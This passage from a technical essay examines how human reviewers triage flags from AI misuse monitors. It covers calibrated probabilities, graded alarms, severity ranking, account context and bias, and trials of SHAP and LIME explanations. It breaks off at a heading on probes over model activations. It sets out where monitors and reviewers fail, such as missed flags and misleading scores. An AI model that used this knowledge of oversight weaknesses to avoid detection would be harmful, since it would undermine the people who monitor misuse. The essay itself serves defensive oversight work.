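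Common measures of calibration can hide the problem. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a true alert and 0 for a false one. When attacks are rare, a system that always outputs zero gets an almost perfect Brier score. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving true and false alerts equal total weight. This weighting is sensible for comparing systems, but it rewards scores that would be accurate if half of all alerts were true. Even the system that does best on this measure would need the correction above before a reviewer could read its scores as probabilities.

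Practitioners want a likelihood figure, mainly for sorting work. *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 people who use, manage or build security tools. The interviewers described four kinds of explanation, one of which was a confidence score, and 14 interviewees thought the score would help. One manager imagined a policy of manually investigating anything below 70% certainty. With the uncorrected score in the table, that policy would let software act unchecked on 11 harmless users for every harmful one. Another interviewee thought a figure such as 72% would only make security people nervous. Nobody said the score would help them understand what had happened.

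Giving reviewers the monitor's error rates and leaving them to work out the probability is risky too. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* (2022), practising radiologists estimated the chance of cancer from a detector's finding and its false-alarm rate. They took the false-alarm rate into account when the detector reported cancer, but not when it reported none. It seems better for the company to calculate the probability and show it to reviewers.

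### Alarms with more than two levels

A graded alarm uses a few levels to show how likely a problem is, such as yellow for possible and red for probable. Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed such alarms in 1988 as an alternative to ordinary alarms, which are either on or off. The few experiments since then mostly favour them. People with graded alarms tend to respond to more of the true alerts and fewer of the false ones, especially when they are busy and the alarm is often wrong.

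In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014) had 44 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did sums to order supplies while an alarm system checked about six containers of the finished product a minute. When it raised an alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, based only on the alert. Thirty per cent of the containers were faulty. The alarm had three versions, which were equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones, and each raised 68 alerts per 100 containers.

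| Alarm system | Alert colour | Alerts | Share true | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-state | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-state | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students acted on every red alert in the graded systems and ignored most of the yellow ones. They made fewer wrong decisions with three states than with two, and fewer still with four, but only because they made fewer needless repairs. They missed about as many faulty containers as with two states, which is the more dangerous mistake. In the three-state group, about 15 faulty containers had yellow alerts, and the students ignored three-quarters of those alerts.

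Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested warnings of nearby aircraft on student pilots and found no benefit from three alert levels over two. Wiczorek and her colleagues suspected that their students had reduced the four alarm states to two by treating amber like red and yellow like green. If so, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold should work just as well. When the group later tested this, the two-state alarm did better than the graded ones. People obeyed all or nearly all of its alarms, which more than made up for the extra faults it missed.

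That result may not apply to AI monitors, because a reviewer can check the transcript, whereas the students could not check anything.

The base rates differ even more. In the earlier example, 900 of the 50,000 flags are true. If the top tenth by score contains 600 of those, its precision is 12%, and the precision of the remaining flags is 0.7%. Both are below the 18% at which the students ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts. Accurate likelihood labels could therefore lead reviewers to skip nearly every flag, including those for the weapons requests the monitor is meant to find.

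### Ranking by probability times severity

Under the earlier rule, a flag is worth checking if *pM*, the probability *p* that it is true times the loss *M* from missing it, outweighs the effort of checking it. A team that can't check everything can start with the highest *pM* and work down. Here *M* is the severity, or more exactly the loss that a correct verdict could still prevent. The table ranks three invented flags from monitors calibrated on data that was half harmful, with the severity of a spam campaign set at 1.

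| Flag | Raw score | Live base rate | Corrected probability | Severity | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail-server exploit | 0.90 | 1% | 8.3% | 20 | 1.7 |
| Making a pathogen more dangerous | 0.99 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Bulk spam | 0.80 | 5% | 17% | 1 | 0.17 |

Ranking by raw score puts the pathogen flag first and the spam flag last. Ranking by corrected probability reverses the order, and ranking by the product puts the exploit first.

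The result depends heavily on severity figures that nobody can measure. If the pathogen request were 2,000 times as bad as spam, it would rank first, and many people would put the ratio far higher. Review time matters too. If the exploit takes 20 minutes to check and the pathogen request takes 5, the pathogen request is the better use of the first few minutes even at a severity of 1,000.

A flag near the top of such a queue can still be almost certainly false, as the pathogen flag is, but a reviewer who sees only "priority 1" may take it for strong evidence of guilt. The priority score in Claude's self-assessments could mislead reviewers in the same way unless they know which factors it combines, so showing probability and severity separately is safer.

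Security teams have tried ranking alerts by the severity level assigned by whoever wrote each detection rule. Uetz and colleagues compared this with risk-based alerting, which also uses the surrounding alerts. They used eight sets of labelled alerts and measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Severity level alone averaged 0.72, and a weighted mix of five simple signals averaged 0.92.

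In one set with 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones, the mix put 43 of the true alerts in the top tenth of the queue, while severity alone put about 29 there. Fewer than 5% of the alerts in that top tenth were true. Ranking helps a team find more attacks in the same number of hours, but reviewers still open one false alert after another. Most of the data came from test networks with simulated users, and the comparison involved no human analysts.

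### The contractor scan

Context means facts about a case from outside the flagged passage, such as who the user is, what the account did before, whether other monitors have flagged it, and what happened afterwards. Anthropic's check of its contractor platforms, disclosed in August 2026, shows how much context can contribute to a review.

The contractor platforms ran for eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers or a log of flags. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people had access. Claude Sonnet 5 went through everything they had typed and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and the remaining 62 came from other use.

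Knowing the source settled 1,135 of the 1,197 flags, or 95%. Nobody needed to know why Claude had marked a transcript. Staff read the other 62 transcripts and a random 30 from red-teaming. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a good or a bad purpose. Many of the red-teaming transcripts were presumably benign triggers. At five minutes each, reading all 1,197 would have taken about 100 hours, and reading 92 took perhaps eight.

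But a source can settle a flag only if the company has good reason to trust it. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, including as a red-teamer. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. An attacker would therefore have had good reason to seek the label that cleared 378 transcripts. A sample of 30 is also small. If 35 of the 378 had concealed real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20. Reading all 378 would have taken roughly 32 hours, which seems reasonable when the concern is biological weapons.

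### How other context changes a verdict

Context changes the odds in the same way as a score does. The mail-server request has an 8.3% probability of coming from a harmful user, or odds of 1 to 11. Suppose that half of the harmless users who send such a request have a verified contract for security testing on file, but only 1 in 50 of the harmful ones do. A contract then multiplies the odds by 0.02 / 0.5, or 0.04, and the probability falls to about 0.4%. If instead the account's earlier messages offer stolen mailboxes for sale, and such messages are 50 times as common among harmful users as among harmless ones, the probability rises from 8.3% to about 82%.

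Software can do some of this before a person sees the flag. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, a 2020 paper on hospital alarms, describes a system that uses information about the patient's condition and sensors to estimate how likely an alarm is to be false. The system can attach that estimate to the notice sent to caregivers.

Earlier flags are more informative when they differ from one another. The best single signal that Uetz and colleagues tested was the number of different detection rules that fired on the same machine within an hour. That signal averaged 0.87 on its own. A misconfigured program can set off one rule hundreds of times, while an attack in several steps tends to set off several rules. By analogy, three unrelated monitors flagging one account in an afternoon are more worrying than forty flags from a single monitor on a chemistry teacher's account.

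Context from after the flagged moment also helps a great deal. The average of 0.92 came from time windows centred on each alert, and it fell to 0.75 when the researchers used only earlier alerts. Centring the window adds a delay of half its length, or 30 minutes for an hour-long window. An offline monitor can easily wait that long, but a blocking monitor has to decide before anything else happens.

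The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed also wanted context. Sixteen of the 18 thought it would help to see similar past cases, and 16 wanted the history of the file or address. One suggested showing how experienced colleagues had prioritised the same kind of alert. Another had found that matches drawn from all customers confused people, and that matches from the analyst's own environment worked better. Seeing past verdicts can also lead reviewers to repeat past mistakes. If Anthropic's reviewers had seen how colleagues handled similar flags on training environments, they might have dismissed even more correct flags.

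More context isn't always better. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that picks out the network traffic measurements most relevant to an alert. Thirteen people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Correct | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All measurements | 65.4% | 187 |
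| Only those the assistant selected | 86.5% | 142 |
| Selected, with the option to view all | 65.4% | 183 |

The gain was 11 more correct answers out of 52, seven of them on harmless traffic that the classifier had mistaken for an attack. The gain disappeared when participants had the option to see everything, though this condition always came last, when they may have been tired. Participants also saw feature attributions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context. It does suggest that novice reviewers, at least, may do better with a few well-chosen facts than with the whole file.

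Missing context can also mislead. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and let the agents search the surrounding logs. Each of the five ways tried for organising the agents' reasoning missed at least 40% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned nothing, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though finding nothing showed that an alert was harmless. A redesigned system that required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

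Human reviewers may make this mistake less often, but they could easily make it. An account with no earlier flags may belong to a harmless user or to an attacker who opened it that morning. A rule's track record can be very useful. In the same data, two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the 1,022 harmless ones, so anyone who knew those rules' history could have caught 98% of the attack alerts without searching any logs. Few rules in real use are likely to separate attacks from harmless activity that well.

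### Privacy and prejudice

Records that help clear one user can also expose another user's private conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use only the personal data they need for a given purpose, which makes it hard to justify reading a year of someone's chats to settle one flag.

A short statement of fact can often replace the records. "Verified security-testing firm" or "three earlier flags, all dismissed after review" gives a reviewer most of what the full history would. For the contractor scan, reviewers needed little more than the source of each transcript. A reviewer who needs more could request it and record the reason. The statement should be based on the company's own checks, because anyone can claim to be a security tester.

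Context can also prejudice a reviewer against a user. Suppose a monitor's flag multiplies the odds of harm by 9, as the score of 0.9 did above. At a base rate of 1%, one flag raises the probability of harm to 8.3%. A reviewer who treats a second flag as independent evidence would put the probability at 45%. But if the monitor has misread the same lecture notes twice, the probability is still 8.3%. Earlier flags should therefore come with their verdicts, and repeated flags on the same material should count once. Uetz and colleagues left adjustments for particular users out of their tests because people set them largely by subjective judgement, which could bias the results.

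Context can sway even experts. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years before, and said that the pair came from a notorious case of mistaken identity. Four of the five changed their verdict. Similarly, a reviewer who first learns that an account has a long record of flags may let that record influence how they read an ambiguous message. As a precaution, the company can ask reviewers to record a provisional judgement of the flagged passage before opening the account's history. This takes a little longer, and for benign triggers the provisional judgement will often be wrong, but it lets the company see which verdicts changed because of the history and check whether they changed for a good reason.

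## Feature attributions: how SHAP explains an alert and what trials found

A reviewer who has a score and a few facts about the user still doesn't know which parts of the case raised the score. A feature attribution shows this by giving each input feature a share of the score. Fraud and security teams mostly apply attributions to tables, in which every case is a row with the same columns, such as payment amount or account age. The best-known method, SHAP, comes from game theory.

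### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP takes the difference between a model's score for one case and its average score, and divides that difference among the input features. It uses a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed in the early 1950s for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee applied the method to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

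Suppose a fraud model's average score is 0.02, and one payment has an unusual amount and comes from a new device. The score is 0.10 with only the amount entered, 0.06 with only the device, and 0.30 with both. The amount therefore adds 0.08 if it is entered first and 0.24 if it is entered second. SHAP averages the two and attributes 0.16 to the amount.

| Order | Amount adds | Device adds |
|---|---|---|
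| Amount first | 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Device first | 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 |
| Average | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The amount receives 0.16 and the device 0.12, which sum to the rise of 0.28.

For a model with a set *N* of *n* features, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in the subset *S* are entered. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *N*∖{*i*}</sub> [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

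The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly a given subset comes before feature *i*. The second is what *i* adds to that subset. With two features, each weight is 1/2.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four of these properties: the shares sum to the whole payout, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, two interchangeable players get equal shares, and when two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games.

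The shares can still hide how much of the rise comes from the two features occurring together. The amount alone adds 0.08, and the device alone adds 0.04. The other 0.16, more than half of the rise, appears only when both are present, and SHAP splits it equally between them. A reviewer who sees 0.16 for the amount and 0.12 for the device can't tell this payment from one in which two unrelated warning signs added up.

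The number of subsets doubles with every extra feature, from 8,192 for 13 features to about 2.6 × 10³³ for the 111 features in a fraud model discussed below. SHAP therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets. For models built from decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids sampling.

### Baselines, correlated features and LIME

Most models can't run with an empty column, so SHAP fills the missing columns with random values from a reference dataset, as Eriksson and Grov (2022) explain in *Towards XAI in the SOC*. In their illustration, an alert scores 0.6 or 0.7 with its original source address and 0.1 when a random address replaces it, so the address has a large influence on the score.

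The choice of reference data, or baseline, can greatly change the explanation. Suppose the fraud team compares the same payment with other flagged payments, most of which also come from new devices. The average score might then be 0.20, with 0.28 for the amount alone, 0.22 for the device alone, and still 0.30 for both. SHAP would now attribute 0.08 to the amount and only 0.02 to the device. Both explanations are correct. The earlier one shows why this payment scores higher than an ordinary payment, and the new one shows why it scores higher than other flagged payments. A reviewer who only sees flagged payments may find the new one more useful, but a chart labelled "new device: 0.12" doesn't show which baseline was used.

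Correlated features cause two further problems. Filling columns at random can produce impossible records, such as a Norwegian billing address with a Brazilian postcode, and the model's scores for these records affect the attributions. Features that nearly always occur together can also split the credit. If the data record both a new device and a new browser, the device's 0.12 might become 0.06 for each, and a display limited to the top few features could leave out both.

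LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each and fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. According to *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), SHAP can also fit a linear formula to altered copies, but it weights them by Shapley's rule instead of by closeness.

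The small example shows the difference if its four scores are treated as the model's outputs for four versions of the payment. The version with neither warning sign is the furthest from the original. If LIME gives it almost no weight, the best linear formula assigns 0.24 to the amount and 0.20 to the device. These sum to 0.44, far more than the actual rise of 0.28, because each number describes how much the score would fall if only that sign were removed. That is reasonable to ask, but it is a different question from how much each sign contributed to the rise. LIME also generates its copies randomly, so two runs can give different explanations of the same alert.

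### Trials with students

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP helps people tell true alerts from false ones. Van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank, but no bank analysts took part. The 159 participants formed three groups, mostly of students, and worked on simplified tasks.

The first experiment involved 102 undergraduates on a machine learning course. A random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, used five census features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students saw only cases where the model had predicted a high income, and judged whether it was right. They were shown each person's features, the model's score for that person and its average score. Each student judged ten of these alerts without SHAP values and then the same ten with them.

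The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. This difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of five percentage points or more in either direction. On separate alerts, students reported nearly the same mental effort without SHAP (4.74 out of 9) as with it (4.81).

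One weakness is that the students gave an answer before they saw the SHAP values, so some may have stuck to it. The second experiment avoided this. Its 57 participants, mainly graduate and PhD students, saw one set of alerts with SHAP and a different set without, with the sets swapped for half of them. This time the model used 13 features to predict whether Portuguese school pupils would pass mathematics.

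SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort, and the timing data did not fit the planned analysis. But this experiment was much less precise. The 95% confidence interval for SHAP's effect on the odds of a correct answer runs from halving them to multiplying them by 2.6. The evidence against a useful gain therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, which used five features and repeated alerts.

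The participants' written reasons show that they did use the explanations. After the first experiment, students discussed their decisions in small groups and wrote 22 reports. They relied most on the person's features and next on the model's confidence score, which worried Weerts and colleagues because raw scores are often badly calibrated. The students took SHAP values that matched their intuitions as a sign that the prediction was right, and they adjusted the score when the values looked odd. One group saw that a capital gain had lowered a score, thought this made no sense, and treated the score as too low.

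In the second experiment, large SHAP values drew attention to features that participants otherwise rarely mentioned. For one pupil, 2 of 20 participants mentioned absences without SHAP, compared with 11 of 29 with it. For another, 1 of 17 mentioned higher education without SHAP, compared with 8 of 27 with it. Effects like these appeared in five of the 14 alerts examined, but the explanations did not measurably change how often participants were right.

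### Trials with fraud analysts

Students judging census records may lack the knowledge to use an explanation. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection. The retailer's model, a type of random forest with 111 features, settled the clearest cases automatically, and the analysts reviewed payments with scores in an uncertain middle band.

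The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that most influenced the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. It came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter is a simpler method that follows a case down each decision tree and, at each split, credits the feature used with the change in the average score.

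| Information shown | Payments | Correct | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right half the time. The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy was no better than chance. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, although none differed significantly from the score alone and none reached the accuracy of the data alone.

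Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts but a different setup. (The researchers describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, which it was not.) This time 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate in the review band. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments.

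The researchers also added two kinds of placebo explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment time. If real explanations beat the score alone but not the placebos, the benefit would come from having something extra to look at.

Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated the revenue that wrong decisions would lose, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn, instead of relying on accuracy. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs the retailer $300, and that declining a legitimate one costs $80, because the customer may pay another way or never come back.

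| Information shown | Revenue lost | Correct | Fraud caught | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

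This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, whereas earlier it had made them less accurate. No explanation significantly improved on the score by any measure of correctness, and the real explanations did about as well as the placebos. SHAP added about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter about 14, and both increases were significant.

Each escalated payment counts as an extra ten minutes. If the average times include that penalty, as the method implies, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved. Of the 16 seconds that SHAP added, about 6 came from more escalations and 10 from the review itself.

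Reviewers caught a smaller share of the fraud in all five conditions with an explanation, real or fake. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the fall from 49% to 38% is roughly eight cases, and none of the differences for the real methods was significant. But the pattern is at least a reason not to assume that an unhelpful explanation is harmless.

Much of the difference in accuracy between the two studies may come from their different shares of fraudulent payments. An analyst who catches 40% of frauds and wrongly declines 12% of legitimate payments is right 64% of the time when half the payments are fraudulent, and 81% of the time when 15% are. Somebody who approved every payment in the second study would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure for a monitor of rare harm, and an experiment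 with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases can mislead even if it uses real reviewers and real data.

The analysts liked the real explanations. They reported being sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also noticed that the placebos were poor and rated the information lower. But neither the added confidence nor the low ratings clearly affected the quality of their decisions. An AI company that only asks its reviewers whether explanations are helpful could easily be wrong about whether they improve decisions.

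The main limitation of both studies is that they depend on three people. These were all the analysts available for that retailer, and statistical models that allowed for differences between them gave the same result for time. Amarasinghe and colleagues also varied their assumptions about the value of each mistake, and their findings held. The order of the conditions is harder to correct for. The analysts always saw the data alone first, then the score, then SHAP as their first explanation. The placebos came last, when the analysts may have already learned to ignore explanations, so the comparison between SHAP and random features is weaker than the table suggests.

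### What security analysts said

In 2022, Eriksson and Grov interviewed ten people from one security operations center and showed them two alerts about a scan, in which somebody probes a network for openings. One alert came from a conventional rule that fires when a single address sends more than 50 packets in a second. The other came from a neural network and was shown with no explanation, a SHAP explanation or a LIME explanation. Each explanation listed three features, with notes on what they meant and how they might matter.

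The interviewees thought the explanations could show them things they would have missed. One said they would never have thought to check some of the values that SHAP and LIME brought up, and that starting with the most important ones sped up the work. As a group, though, the interviewees thought that neither kind of alert was faster to analyze and that the neural network's alerts required more knowledge. They also wanted to understand the model as a whole, which Eriksson and Grov had expected to matter only to the people who build it. Nobody measured whether the explanations led to faster or better verdicts.

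*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that surveyed 248 security professionals and interviewed 24, found less interest in feature scores. Analysts wanted a short summary, signs of a known attack and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using detailed feature graphs during live work, and one said that feature scores would not be the first thing to look at. Participants were also willing to accept output from a less accurate model if its explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, so a persuasive explanation could lead reviewers to trust a worse model. The study did not time or score any triage, so its claim that tailored explanations make triage more efficient rests on what participants said.

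### How much recent work measures decisions

Many papers recommend attributions to analysts without testing them with analysts. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) classified 75 studies of explainable machine learning in security. Of these, 58% aimed to help the people who use a model's output, but only 14% of cases included a user study.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has many of the same gaps. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threat Detection* (2025) argues that SHAP lets analysts quickly see which features triggered an alert, and cites earlier work for the claim that this shortens review times in fraud detection. It also suggests ranking alerts by their SHAP impact. If that means adding up each alert's SHAP values, the sum is the alert's score minus the baseline, so the ranking would be the same as ranking by score.

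Other papers test the explanations themselves. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (2025) used real alerts from the SOC at Tallinn University of Technology to compare SHAP, LIME and two other methods on computed measures, including faithfulness. *Evaluation of explainable artificial intelligence techniques* compared SHAP with LIME on card fraud and reported that SHAP gave better results but LIME ran faster. Such tests can eliminate bad methods, but an explanation that reflects the model perfectly can still be no help to the person reading it.

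*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) asked 15 participants about a SHAP-based intrusion detector. It relied on self-reports and left measures of behaviour to future work. This is weak evidence of a benefit, given that the fraud analysts' confidence was misplaced.

Two recent studies measured participants' decisions. The gain in the ContextBuddy trial by Singh and colleagues can't be credited to SHAP, because the assistant also selected the relevant measurements. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI recommendation and recorded accuracy, speed and workload. It also logged each time a participant changed an initial verdict after reading the explanation. AI companies could usefully copy this measure, especially if they count changes from wrong to right separately from changes from right to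 wrong. The recommendations in this study came from a fixed template, so it is better evidence about how to present advice than about whether a detector's attributions help.

### Why an attribution may not help

An attribution describes the model's behaviour, but a reviewer has to judge the event. Suppose two customers make payments that look identical in all 111 columns, and one of them is a thief. Both payments get the same score and the same SHAP values, including 0.16 for the unusual amount, even if the honest customer is buying an engagement ring. SHAP calculates these values from the model and the data the model already has, so they add no new evidence about the customer. The source labels in Anthropic's contractor scan, by contrast, did add evidence.

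An attribution can therefore improve a verdict only by directing the reviewer to something important in the record or by exposing a mistake by the model, as the capital gain did for the students. Neither helps much if the reviewer would have found the important details anyway. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspected this was true of the fraud analysts, who seemed to rely on the same signals as the model.

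The features may also mean nothing to the reviewer. In Eriksson and Grov's SHAP example, the top features were a protocol value of "ipv6-no", a "source to destination" time to live of 254 and a TCP window of 0. Time to live is a counter that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through, and its starting value depends on the sender's software. A high SHAP value for 254 could simply reflect that the researchers who built the training data ran their attacks from one kind of machine. In that case, an analyst who took 254 as a sign of attackers in general would be wrong, even though the explanation accurately described the model.

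Methods can also disagree about the same alert. Jesus and colleagues compared the six features that each method listed. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of them, or about three of the six, while LIME shared 41% with SHAP and only 23.5% with TreeInterpreter. LIME used just 34 of the 111 features across all its explanations, and its most common feature appeared in about 90% of them, so often that a reviewer would soon stop noticing it.

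Bhusal and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed even more sharply about a neural network that detects anomalies in computer logs. For one sequence of ten events, three methods gave the most weight to the first event, the receipt of a block of data. Other methods counted the same event as evidence against an anomaly. A security expert with more than ten years of experience was surprised that so many methods ranked it first and thought a different event should have been.

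Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things, as SHAP and LIME did in the payment example. But a reviewer can't know which one to believe, and choosing the one that fits their own view defeats the purpose of an explanation. In a second test by Bhusal and colleagues, on malicious PDF files, another expert immediately said they would use only the methods that ranked certain image features first. If the model had relied on something else, this rule would have selected the least faithful explanations.

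A more basic worry is that an explanation may not reflect what the model learned. Bhusal and colleagues cite research in which some attribution methods gave nearly the same result after the researchers replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers. This replacement erases what the network learned, so an explanation that barely changes afterward can't be describing it.

### The case for keeping attributions

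One good reply from defenders of attributions is that they are mainly useful to the people who build monitors, for whom it is an advantage that an attribution describes the model. Nadeem and colleagues show how a designer can use attributions to find and remove a feature that the model should not rely on, such as an accident of the training data, though they also show cases in which the designer could draw the wrong conclusion. If a developer removes the time-to-live feature because of one SHAP chart, reviewers may get thousands fewer false alerts without seeing the chart themselves.

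The other reply is that the trials tested a poor way of using attributions. They added a list of features to everything else on the screen, which gave analysts more to read. The fraud analysts suggested using attributions to rearrange the screen so that the most important details appear together, without scrolling. They also wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been. One analyst said checking the explanations took time but would take less as trust grew. The experiment also lacked the regular feedback on mistakes that analysts get in normal work. Rastogi and colleagues propose showing a brief summary at triage and keeping Shapley plots for senior analysts who ask for them.

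These ideas are plausible but mostly untested, apart from the ContextBuddy result. In a 2018 study by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better when they saw a model's predictions with SHAP explanations than when they saw neither. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that no condition showed the predictions without the explanations, so the improvement may have come entirely from the predictions.

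The fraud trials also cover only payments the model was uncertain about. A monitor's most confident flags might be easier to explain, because one or two features may account for most of the score. The current evidence gives a company more reason to provide attributions to its developers than to add them to every flag.

### What changes when the input is text

Conversations and agent transcripts have no fixed columns, so before SHAP or LIME can explain a flag on the mail-server request, someone has to decide whether the features are words, sentences or whole messages. One clear advantage of text is that reviewers can read a highlighted phrase such as "without the owner noticing" in context, without a technical glossary.

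Rastogi and colleagues illustrate this with a line from a server log that records a failed password for an invalid user named "admin". LIME highlights "Failed password", "invalid user" and "admin", while SHAP gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the sender's address. The highlights are easy to understand, but they cover most of what matters in a line that an analyst can read in two seconds, so they are less useful here than in a transcript that runs for hours.

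Choosing a baseline is harder for text. SHAP can replace a missing amount with another customer's amount, but the fourth word of a sentence has no typical value. Deleting or blanking out words produces broken text that was rare in the monitor's training data, so its scores for that text may mean little. The meaning of a word also depends heavily on the words around it. "Kill" is alarming in one conversation but routine in another about stopping a computer process, and removing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Whole messages are safer units, but a reviewer still has a lot to search when the highlighted message is 800 words long.

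Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, removes one part of the input at a time and records how far the score falls. It fails when evidence is repeated, as often happens in long transcripts. Suppose a user mentions selling stolen mailboxes in two separate messages, and the monitor's score is 0.05 with neither message and 0.85 with either one or both. Removing one message doesn't change the score, so occlusion gives both messages zero, and the reviewer sees no highlight on the most incriminating parts of the conversation. SHAP adds the messages in both possible orders and averages how much each one raises the score. The first message added raises it by 0.80 and the second adds nothing, so each message gets 0.40.

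That better answer requires many more runs of the monitor. If SHAP needs 1,000 altered copies per flag, explaining the 50,000 flags in the earlier example takes 50 million runs, half as many as it takes to score all 100 million conversations once. This may be practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model, unless the company explains only the flags that people will open. The next section covers a separate technique, which attributes a probe's score to individual tokens.

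The closest evidence on highlighted text comes from a task unlike triage. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, something people do little better than chance. Highlighting the words that influenced a classifier improved their accuracy slightly, and showing them the classifier's prediction improved it much more. A reviewer of AI conversations can usually recognise a harmful passage after finding it, so highlights might save time even if they don't improve judgement. To test that, a company could give reviewers long transcripts with a realistic share of harmful ones. It could place some of the highlights at random, since the fraud analysts did about as well with random features as with SHAP.

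## Explaining a flag raised from a model's internal activations

Attributing a text classifier's score with SHAP can take a thousand extra runs per flag. A simple probe's score is a sum, so anyone with the activations can break it into parts without extra runs, but it is harder to say what those parts mean.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

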